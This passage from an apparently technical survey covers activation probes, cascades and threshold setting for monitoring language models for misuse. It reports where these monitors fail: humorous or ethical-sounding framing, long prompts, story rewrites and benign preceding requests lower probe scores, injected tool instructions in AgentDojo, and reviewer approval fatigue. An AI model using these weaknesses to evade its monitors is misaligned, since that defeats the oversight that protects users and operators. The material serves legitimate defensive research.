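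Hand-written prompts revealed some of the cues the probe relied on. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". Humour could lower a high-stakes prompt's score, as could ethical-sounding language, such as advocating "responsible money laundering". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary.

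Adding 32 labelled examples from the deployment setting to the probe's synthetic training data clearly improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic data still helped when 256 real examples were available.

The researchers also built a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute checks every case and passes some to one that uses more. They ranked the cases by probe score, sent those closest to the median to a language model, and averaged the two scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model as the second stage, sending 40% of cases worked as well as running that model on all of them.

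This routing rule suits the test data better than it would suit most deployments. Half the test cases were high-stakes, so the median was probably close to the boundary between the two classes. If only 1% of real conversations are high-stakes, the median conversation is plainly ordinary, and the cascade would send easy cases to its second stage. An operator would have to route cases near the decision threshold instead.

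### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes used one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and were applied only to the user's side of the conversation. The training prompts were short, but users can submit up to about a million tokens, for instance by pasting in whole code repositories.

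In such prompts, averaging hides a short harmful request from a probe, just as it hides a short strange passage from a novelty score. Attention pooling can concentrate on the harmful tokens, but its weights must still add up to 1 over all the tokens, so a long prompt can dilute the signal here too. The researchers therefore tried taking a maximum. Their MultiMax design adds up the highest value that each of H learned directions finds anywhere in the prompt:

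f = Σₕ maxⱼ vₕᵀyⱼ,

where yⱼ is token j's activation vector after a small neural network has transformed it.

A maximum has the opposite weakness, since a single harmless token can cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 such tokens has about a 59% chance of containing at least one that does. The design selected for further tests is a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

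The table shows error rates for five probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier. The rewritten attacks are harmful requests that another model placed in a story.

| Detector | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
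| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, MultiMax in use | 44.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handled long prompts almost as well as one trained on them, which would have cost 22 times as much to train. But it missed more than 40% of rewritten attacks and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns. No design was best on every kind of data.

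Kramár and colleagues compared detectors using a weighted error that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The selected probe's weighted error was 2.64%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 2.04%, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much to run.

The cascade applies two thresholds to the probe's score. It accepts a prompt that scores at or below τ₁, flags one that scores at or above τ₂, and sends only the prompts in between to the language model, Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since put probes based on this work into production.

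### A probe as the first stage

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade at Anthropic that protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe on the activations of every layer, and it scores the exchange continuously while the model writes its answer. The probe performed worse when it used fewer layers.

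Scoring an unfinished answer complicates the training. The labels describe whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often starts harmlessly. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share the same opening, ordinary training pushes the probe's output towards 0.5 throughout that opening. To avoid this, the researchers weight the loss at each token t in proportion to

exp(z̄ₜ/T),

where z̄ₜ is the probe's logit averaged over the last 16 tokens and T is a constant, here 1. A position with a logit of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe can rate the shared opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange costs a lot. The averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering the probe.

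When the probe's score exceeds its threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final logit combines the two:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalations. Users would have noticed at once if the probe had refused everything it flagged. The previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers had refused 0.38% in an earlier test. The new system also needed only 3.5% as much computation as the researchers' own version of that generation.

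The second stage corrects some of the probe's mistakes, such as its more frequent flagging of harmless scientific questions. The probe also adds information that the text classifier lacks. On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores were less correlated with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining the two classifiers. An earlier paper, *Activation Monitoring*, had similarly found that probes and text classifiers made uncorrelated errors.

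Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. They found no single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

A cascade still misses any attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless, because the exchange never reaches the second stage. With an averaging probe like the first one in the Gemini table, the cascade could miss most attacks hidden in long prompts.

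### Finding the harmful part of a long task

A model working as an agent may take hundreds of steps with software tools, and only a few of those steps may be harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for this case on Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and uses activations from one layer. A small recurrent network updates a running summary at every token, so the score also depends on earlier messages.

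A language model judge split recorded sessions into segments, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each segment. In a matched comparison, probes trained on these labels located harm far better than probes trained on one label per session, though the session-label probes were slightly better at telling harmful sessions from harmless ones.

The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. They then compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model that scored the text of each segment.

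| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless segments flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Separate harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Separate harmless security requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The first row shows a gap of 20 percentage points, but the probe also flagged more harmless segments. It still had a clear lead when Alfano and colleagues compared it with the text monitor at equal false-positive rates of up to 10%. The two performed similarly on whole sessions, so an operator who only needs to know which sessions to review gains little accuracy from the probe. On separate requests, the text monitor was better at low false-positive rates.

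The probe also had the advantage of training on more than a million segments labelled by the same judge that labelled the test set, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per segment. Part of the probe's lead may therefore come from fitting that judge's labelling patterns.

Many of the probe's false alarms were in sessions that also contained real harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless segments in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of segments in sessions with no harm. When the researchers inspected false alarms from the harmful sessions, many seemed to be harmful segments that the judge had missed.

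When attacks that an automated attacker had already used successfully against Beam were replayed, the probe reduced their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adapt to it. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe slowed Beam's output by 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor and by 4.8% when it shared one with the model.

### When the probe meets unfamiliar data

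A probe can learn any feature that separates its training examples. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish one collection of harmful prompts from one collection of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two other harmful collections, depending on the model and the training data.

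The harmless training prompts were mostly instructions and the harmful ones mostly questions, so the probes may have learned to recognize questions. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the original collections, which suggests the probes didn't need to represent harm.

To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but keep their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes labelled 63% to 92% of the resulting prompts as malicious. After GPT-4o had also rephrased the prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly. In another set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the probes labelled 40% to 80% as malicious.

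These results look much worse than those of the high-stakes probes, which were also tested on unfamiliar datasets. Broader training data and the removal of telltale words probably explain some of the difference. The measures also differ. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy can fall if all the scores shift past a fixed threshold.

The cyber-misuse probe's performance depended on its training mix. Trained only on sessions from an automated attack campaign, it scored 0.937 on new sessions from that campaign but 0.698 on sessions from real use and outside vendors. These scores are a version of AUROC limited to low false-positive rates, where guessing scores 0.5. Trained on a mixed set of about the same size, the probe scored 0.930 and 0.836 respectively. Changes within the campaign, such as replacing simulated tools with real ones, mostly made little difference to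 the scores.

A probe may fail on a new kind of input even when the activations still contain the information it needs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model's output is correct. Probes trained on one kind of task often failed on another, especially when the outputs were long. A new probe trained on the second task worked well, so the activations still indicated which outputs were correct, but in a different way. In such cases the remedy is to retrain the probe with labels from the new task, and a better pooling method may not help.

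Some probes keep working when the inputs differ from their training data. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies how models mix up the items in a prompt. A probe trained once kept its advantage over the models' own confidence on all six models when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. When they made two changes at once, it kept the advantage on five. These changes leave the task the same, so they are milder than a move to a new kind of harm.

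Probes trained on sparse-autoencoder features, which might seem closer to real concepts than raw activations, have given mixed results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested them on eight datasets with covariate shift, such as translation into another language, and found that they often generalized worse than plain logistic regression on raw activations. But Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that when a probe for personal data was trained on synthetic text and applied to real text, sparse-autoencoder features generalized much better than the alternatives.

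### Can novelty warn that a probe is unreliable?

A linear probe's output doesn't show whether an activation is far from the probe's training data. In the two-component example, a prompt at (30, 40) would get a logit of 27 and be classified as "harmful" with near certainty, even if no training example of either kind lay near it. A designer could fit a second score on all the probe's training activations, harmful and harmless together, and escalate any case far from both groups. A known kind of attack would then count as familiar, because the probe has been trained to classify it.

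Wang, Ku and colleagues built such a warning into the probe in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing* (2023). Their method computes a distribution of classifiers that fit the labelled examples. The probe has enough evidence when these classifiers agree on a probability, even one close to 0.5, and lacks evidence when they disagree.

In one example, the probe gave an olive a 57% chance of being a fruit, with high confidence in that figure, since people also disagree about whether olives are fruit. Another example used an invented category, "blicket", introduced with an olive in a martini glass. The probe gave an olive on a tree a 91% chance of being a blicket, but with low confidence. An operator who saw only the probabilities would put more trust in the blicket verdict, even though it was the less reliable one. On images, this measure of confidence detected out-of-distribution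 inputs about as well as standard methods.

For language models, a simple check on input length could sometimes serve as a warning. The attack prompts used to train the Gemini probes were under 10,000 tokens long, and the long test prompts averaged over 900,000, so a length check would have flagged every long prompt that the averaging probe failed on. Mahalanobis distance is an obvious candidate for detecting subtler shifts. *TrustMix* (2026) uses it to measure how far inputs have moved from a pretrained model's training data, and finds that in deeper networks, including intermediate layers gives a better signal than using the last layer alone.

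Such a warning would also flag many correct verdicts. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (2026) reports that, in one image classifier, nearly 40% of correct predictions came with large changes in the activations but only small changes in the pattern behind the decision. If probes behave similarly, an operator who escalates every case with unfamiliar activations will trigger many unnecessary reviews.

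The warning would miss other errors. The probes misjudged the question about making bread because it has almost the same form as the harmful training prompts, so a novelty score fitted on those prompts might well rate it as familiar. Distance from the training examples can show that a probe had no relevant ones, but not that it learned the wrong pattern from those it had.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) instead predicts a probe's AUROC on a new task from statistics of that task's activations. This could help an operator decide whether to reuse a probe for a new product, but not which individual verdicts to doubt.

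The main experiments on the high-stakes, Gemini and cyber-misuse probes all include unfamiliar data, but none tests whether a novelty score would have predicted the probe's mistakes. Until someone tests this, it may be safer to use novelty to choose what to label next. Reviewers could label the cases farthest from the probe's training data, and the designer could add them to the training set. The high-stakes probes improved after only 32 new examples, but those were a random sample, and unusual cases might improve a probe more or less than typical ones.

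## What do false alarms cost, and how should the threshold be set?

Probes and novelty detectors output scores, and the threshold set on those scores determines how many cases reach a reviewer and how many of those need review. A false-positive rate that looks small in a research paper can still mean that nearly every alarm is false, because ordinary cases usually far outnumber the cases that need review.

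Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, 100 of them need review, and the trigger catches 80 of those. At an FPR of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 of the other 999,900 requests, so only 0.8% of its alarms are correct. At an FPR of 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and 7% of its alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the FPR would have to be 0.008%.

If a share π of all cases needs review, the share of alarms that are right is

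π TPR / (π TPR + (1 − π) FPR).

Research datasets often contain equal numbers of target and ordinary cases. On such a dataset, 99% of the alarms from the trigger with the 1% FPR would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings, because AUROC does not depend on π.

If a review takes two minutes, 10,079 alarms a day would keep 42 people busy for eight hours each. A cascade spares reviewers most of these alarms by having a second model check them first. An operator can also rank the alarms so that reviewers see the most serious cases first, even if they never finish the list. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess each conversation after it responds and assign a priority for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified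 as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

### When a review is worth its cost

An earlier section gave the condition for escalating a single case: the expected loss that the review avoids must exceed the cost of the review. To turn this into a threshold, let r(s) be the probability that a case with score s needs review, B the average loss that reviewing such a case prevents, and c the cost of a review. Escalation pays when

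r(s) B > c.

If a review costs $5 and prevents an average loss of $1,000 when a case needs it, the review breaks even when the probability that the case needs it is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. The $1,000 average already allows for reviewers who miss the problem.

By this standard, even the trigger with 0.8% correct alarms is worth running. It prevents losses of $80,000 a day and costs about $50,400 in reviews, for a net gain of $29,600. But a stricter threshold might do better. Suppose raising it cuts the FPR to 0.1% and the number of cases caught from 80 to 60. The trigger then prevents $60,000 in losses for $5,300 in reviews, a net gain of $54,700. Of the roughly 9,000 alarms removed, only 20 were correct, or 0.2%, which is below the break-even probability. An operator should therefore apply the rule to the cases just above the threshold, since a trigger can save money overall even when thousands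 of its reviews cost more than they save.

Maximizing a measure that ignores the base rate can lead to a poor threshold. Dang and colleagues recommend maximizing the geometric mean of recall and specificity, which worked well on their image datasets. This measure is 0.89 at a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and 0.90 at a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, so maximizing it would mean choosing the second threshold. In the example, that threshold would catch ten more cases a day but raise 90,000 more false alarms.

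The cost c depends on where the case goes. A human review takes staff time and delays the answer, a stronger model uses more computation, and an automatic refusal takes little staff time or computation but leaves the user without an answer. An operator who counts only staff time will therefore set the trigger to refuse too many requests.

If reviewers don't have time for every case worth reviewing, the operator should pick the cases with the highest expected savings. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested this on fraud detection with nine simulated analysts. Their system estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each case correctly, then assigns cases to minimize the total cost of errors within each analyst's workload limit. This lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. They also warn against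 training a model to specialize in the cases it keeps, because it would handle other cases badly on a day when few analysts were available.

Estimating r(s) requires outcomes. For scores above the threshold, these come from reviewers' verdicts on past alarms. For scores below it, the operator has to sample unflagged cases, which quickly becomes impractical. In the example, about 990,000 unflagged requests include 20 missed cases, so a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 requests to find one.

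### False alarms over a whole task

The alarm unit is the piece of work that one false alarm disrupts, such as a request, a conversation or a whole task. One unit can include many checks. If a trigger checks every step of an agent's work and any alarm stops the task, the alarm unit is the whole task.

If each of n checks independently gives a false alarm with probability p, the chance of at least one is

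1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that with a false positive rate of 5% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five checks, 40.1% over ten, and 64.2% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% over a ten-check task, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% per check. Running a second trigger alongside the first adds false alarms in a similar way.

Checks within a task are rarely independent, because they share much of the same text. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary tasks with at least one false alarm over ten checks can range from 5%, when the same tasks set off every check, to 50%, when no two false alarms fall in the same task. An operator therefore can't work out the rate per task from the rate per check alone. Gao solves this by taking the highest score within each ordinary task and setting the threshold on these maxima.

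The rule can also require several alarms before it involves a person. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automatic check can block a risky command, and the model then usually finds a safer way or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### How many ordinary cases a threshold needs

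A threshold set on a small sample may be too low by chance. To see how large the sample must be, suppose the designer draws m independent ordinary cases and uses their highest score as the threshold. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all ordinary cases exceed. The true FPR is above 5% only if the threshold is below t, which requires all m cases to score below t. The probability of that is 0.95ᵐ.

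For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%. It is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so the minimum is 59. For a limit α and an allowed chance of error δ, the condition is

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At the same confidence, a 10% limit takes 29 cases, a 1% limit takes 299 and a 0.1% limit takes 2,995. The 0.008% limit needed for half the alarms to be correct in the opening example would take more than 37,000 cases, and someone would have to confirm that each is ordinary.

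A larger sample allows a lower threshold, which catches more. With 372 ordinary cases and a 5% limit, Gao could use the twelfth-highest score, so 11 ordinary cases would set off an alarm. Without the confidence requirement, the limit would allow 18. The requirement reduces detection somewhat even with a sample this large.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that future ordinary cases come from the same distribution. Ten messages from one user don't count as ten independent cases, and a sample from March is weak evidence about a product that opens to new countries in April. The calculation also doesn't guarantee how many target cases the trigger will catch.

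*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) shows that an operator can instead limit missed detections and accept the resulting false-alarm rate, which is high when the limit is low. Setting such a limit also requires labelled target cases. By the same reasoning as before, certifying that a trigger misses at most 5% of target cases takes at least 59 labelled ones. A designer who wants to catch unforeseen failures has no labelled examples of them.

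### An audit of four monitors

Gao's audit, published in October 2026, applied certified thresholds in four settings. Its monitors were probes, but the procedure for setting a threshold is the same for a novelty score. For the main activation monitor in each setting, the table's second column gives the number of independent ordinary cases available for setting the threshold, and the last two columns give the results on separate test data.

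| What the monitor should detect | Ordinary cases | AUROC | With a 5% limit | With a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% false alarms, 50.0% caught | 2.0% false alarms, 64.6% caught |
| Requests the model is about to refuse | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% false alarms, 71.9% caught | 8.7% false alarms, 77.8% caught |
| Injected instructions the agent will carry out | 100 | 0.803 | 0.0% false alarms, 5.3% caught | 18.7% false alarms, 52.6% caught |
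| Web tasks the agent will fail | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the first setting, 69 cases were barely enough for a 5% limit on false alarms, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. That threshold was much stricter than necessary. It produced only 1% false alarms and probably caused some of the missed detections.

The third setting used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool results that contain injected instructions. The monitor had to predict, before the agent's next action, whether the agent would obey them. Gao ran each case ten times and treated the ten attempts as one alarm unit.

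A second activation monitor in this setting averaged the activations over the whole request instead of using the last token. This is the monitor from the first section that caught none of the 38 target cases, despite having the highest AUROC in this setting (0.92). With 100 ordinary cases, the 5% limit put the threshold at the second-highest ordinary score, which no target case exceeded. Even with the 10% limit, the monitor caught only 4 of the 38. A couple of high-scoring ordinary cases determined the 5% threshold, but they hardly affect the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of target and ordinary cases. The AUROC was also calculated on single attempts, whereas the threshold applied to the highest score in ten attempts.

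The thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate produced too many false alarms. The last-token monitor flagged 14 of 75 ordinary cases, or 18.7%. A monitor that used only text and other visible information flagged 15, or 20.0%, as did a combination of the two. If the cases used to set the threshold and those used to test it had come from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have had less than a 0.2% chance of giving so many false alarms. The two sets contained different user tasks, and that difference was apparently enough to break the 10% guarantee.

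The unit used to count alarms also mattered. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and set new thresholds, the false-alarm rate was 8.8% for the text monitor and 11.8% for the combined monitor, though both rates come from only 34 ordinary cases.

In the fourth setting, 23 ordinary cases were too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, so the monitor never raised an alarm. An operator who looked only at the false-alarm rate would see 0% and could mistake it for good performance.

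Gao also tried training a probe for low false-alarm rates. On refusals, this lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm limit it raised the share caught from 77.8% to 81.1% and reduced false alarms from 8.7% to 6.7%. Selecting by AUROC would therefore have rejected the probe that performed better at that limit. The gain isn't dependable, since a version trained for the 5% limit caught only 57.4%, down from 71.9%, and Gao had already seen the test results when designing the experiment.

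The audit used small models, and its AgentDojo test had only 38 target cases, two below the planned minimum. The audit shows several ways a good AUROC can fail to produce a good trigger, but not how common they are.

### When the users or the model change

A threshold that was right at launch can become wrong when the inputs change. In the AgentDojo result, an input-side example, the agent and the text monitor stayed the same, but on new user tasks the monitor's false-alarm rate was twice its limit. New languages and file formats can likewise raise the false-alarm rate of a perplexity filter.

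Activation scores have this problem too, because new inputs produce new activations. The last-token monitor did almost as badly as the text monitor on the new tasks, and the autoencoder detector described earlier flagged up to 92% of unfamiliar harmless text. An activation score can also become wrong when the operator updates the model, even if the inputs stay the same.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) updated two open-weight models and tested how well unchanged linear probes still worked on them. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal data and requests the model should refuse. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, caused large drops in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, while fine-tuning caused them in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal data were the most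 fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests across all updates, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

The updated activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. Probes that Duan retrained on them typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested a repair that needed no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained just half the lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

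AUROC can also stay almost constant while the threshold fails, because it does not change when an update raises all the scores together. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of probes for harmful prompts to give an FPR of 1%, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed through public model updates. In the worst case, Mistral 7B's update from the base model to the instruction-following model, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.006.

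The FPR at least doubled in eight of nine tests that mostly involved such base-model updates. Operators more often replace one instruction-following model with another. In nine tests that mostly involved updates of this kind, the FPR at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups of tests also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference. The fall was more dangerous than the increases because an operator might have welcomed fewer false alarms without noticing that the monitor also missed more harmful prompts. In that test, which updated Mistral's instruction-following model from one version to the next, the share of harmful prompts caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973.

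An operator who has kept a set of harmless prompts can easily fix this by resetting the threshold. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 such prompts through the updated model and reset the threshold to flag the top 1% of scores. In the nine tests with base-model updates, this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Resetting the threshold doesn't restore detection where the update has made the probe itself worse. After the Mistral base-model update, the probe with the new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update.

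Mapping the activations does not replace this step. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and both preserved the AUROC. But the false positive rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind, and in 13 of 27 with the other.

A new threshold is enough only if the score still ranks cases well. For a novelty score, the operator should also recompute the means, covariances or stored neighbours from the reference data. This requires no labels, so a novelty score is easier to refit than a probe, but the operator must have kept the original inputs, and privacy rules may forbid keeping them. The refitted score may also be worse than the old one. For example, further training made Mahalanobis distance less effective on bacterial DNA. The operator can detect such a decline only by testing the score on target cases.

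Other researchers are trying to build probes that need less maintenance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor examples. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B to refuse harmful requests lowered the performance of standard probes by as much as 8.1 points in one setting. Probes with a global set of anchors dropped by an average of 0.1 to 1.2 points. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) attempts the harder task of moving a probe to a different model using only unlabelled text, and finds that a simple probe with no settings to tune transfers best.

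Input scores based only on the user's text avoid most of this work, and Duan notes that text classifiers are easier to reuse across models. But the new model may make different mistakes, so a case with the same score can be more or less likely to need review than before. Some updates also change the default system prompt, which shifts any input score computed from it.

If the threshold is recalibrated on live traffic to always flag, say, the top 1% of requests, the trigger can't flag a larger share during a wave of attacks. Shire and Kim tested a similar rule that kept the threshold at the same rank in the traffic after an update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the threshold rose too, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of them. Recalibrating on a stored set of harmless prompts avoids this problem and isolates the effect of a new model, but only recent prompts that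 someone has checked can show the effect of new users.

### What reviewers can handle

The cost rule assumes that every review is equally reliable, but reviewers become less reliable as alarms accumulate. Anthropic measured this with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

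Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and this rate did not fall in longer sessions. The company published these results to support making the check the default. Testers may also be less careful in a test environment than with their own files. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of requests to run individual actions. Most of those actions were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention to some kinds of question than to others.

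At these rates, a more sensitive trigger can lead reviewers to stop fewer targets. The two thresholds discussed earlier passed on 80 and 60 of the day's 100 target cases. If the first produces so many alarms that reviewers recognize only 5% of the targets they receive, they stop 4. If the second produces few enough that they recognize 17%, they stop about 10. Trained security staff should do much better than these testers, but the same trade-off applies. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to argue that more escalations can make oversight worse, but it did not test human reviewers.

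Users who get too many approval requests may stop reviewing them altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave too little information, such as a command without its effect on the files. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. An operator who treats such approvals as evidence that the alarms were false may make the trigger less sensitive for the wrong reason.

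*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that in a US government consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

Fatigue can also make reviewers raise false alarms. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's deferral rule tracks a reviewer's recent accuracy and keeps more cases with the model when that accuracy falls. In three tasks with simulated reviewers, this rule led to more accurate decisions than one that assumed reviewers' accuracy was constant. To use it, an operator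 must learn fairly soon whether past reviews were right.

The average number of alarms per day is a poor guide to the number in the worst hour, because a single unusual event can make many cases look new at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and that the sudden increase in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they would send fewer requests.

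Two months later, about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control*. That ratio works only if few cars need help at the same time. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a senator's questions about such workers, but none disclosed how often the workers step in.

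Delays grow quickly when alarms arrive faster than reviewers can clear them. Suppose ten reviewers each clear one case a minute. They can keep up with eight alarms a minute, but if an unusual event produces 30 a minute for ten minutes, 200 cases are waiting at the end, and the last of them waits another 20 minutes. The operator therefore needs a fallback that is safe without a reviewer, such as pausing the task, though even stopping can be dangerous for a car in the middle of a junction.

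### Who receives the false alarms

The overall FPR can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. Suppose a tenth of an operator's users write in a language that is rare in the reference data, and the trigger flags 10% of their ordinary requests but 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall FPR is 1.1%, yet these users' requests account for 92% of the false alarms.

The available measurements compare kinds of task and prompt, not groups of people. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor's FPR at the 5% limit was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks that used Slack. The Slack figure comes from two false alarms in 14 cases, so the true difference could be much smaller. Shire and Kim found a larger effect with 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. After the Mistral base-model update, a probe at a middle layer flagged 48% of them, up from 5%. People who ask about medicines,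 weapons in fiction or computer security would probably notice such a change long before it stood out in the overall rate.

An operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but each one needs its own sample. Certifying a 1% limit for 20 languages would take at least 5,980 ordinary cases, 299 in each language. A higher threshold for one language also makes the trigger miss more target cases in that language, and an attacker may be able to choose the language.

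## Does using both signals together help?

An operator with an input score and an activation score can escalate a case when either score exceeds its threshold, when both do, or when a joint score computed from the two is high enough. Suppose each trigger flags 1% of ordinary cases and catches 50% of target cases. The table compares two triggers that fire independently with two that always fire on the same cases.

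| Rule | Ordinary cases flagged, independent | Ordinary cases flagged, overlapping | Target cases caught, independent | Target cases caught, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger alone | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Either fires | 1.99% | 1% | 75% | 50% |
| Both fire | 0.01% | 1% | 25% | 50% |

If two triggers each have a 1% false-positive rate and are independent, escalating when either fires gives a combined false-positive rate of about 2% (1 − 0.99²), while escalating only when both fire gives 0.01% (0.01²). If the triggers always fire together, adding the second changes nothing.

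In a service with a million requests a day, 100 of which need review, escalating when either of two independent triggers fires catches 75 of the 100 and raises about 19,900 false alarms, so 0.4% of alarms are correct. Escalating only when both fire catches 25 and raises about 100 false alarms, so 20% are correct.

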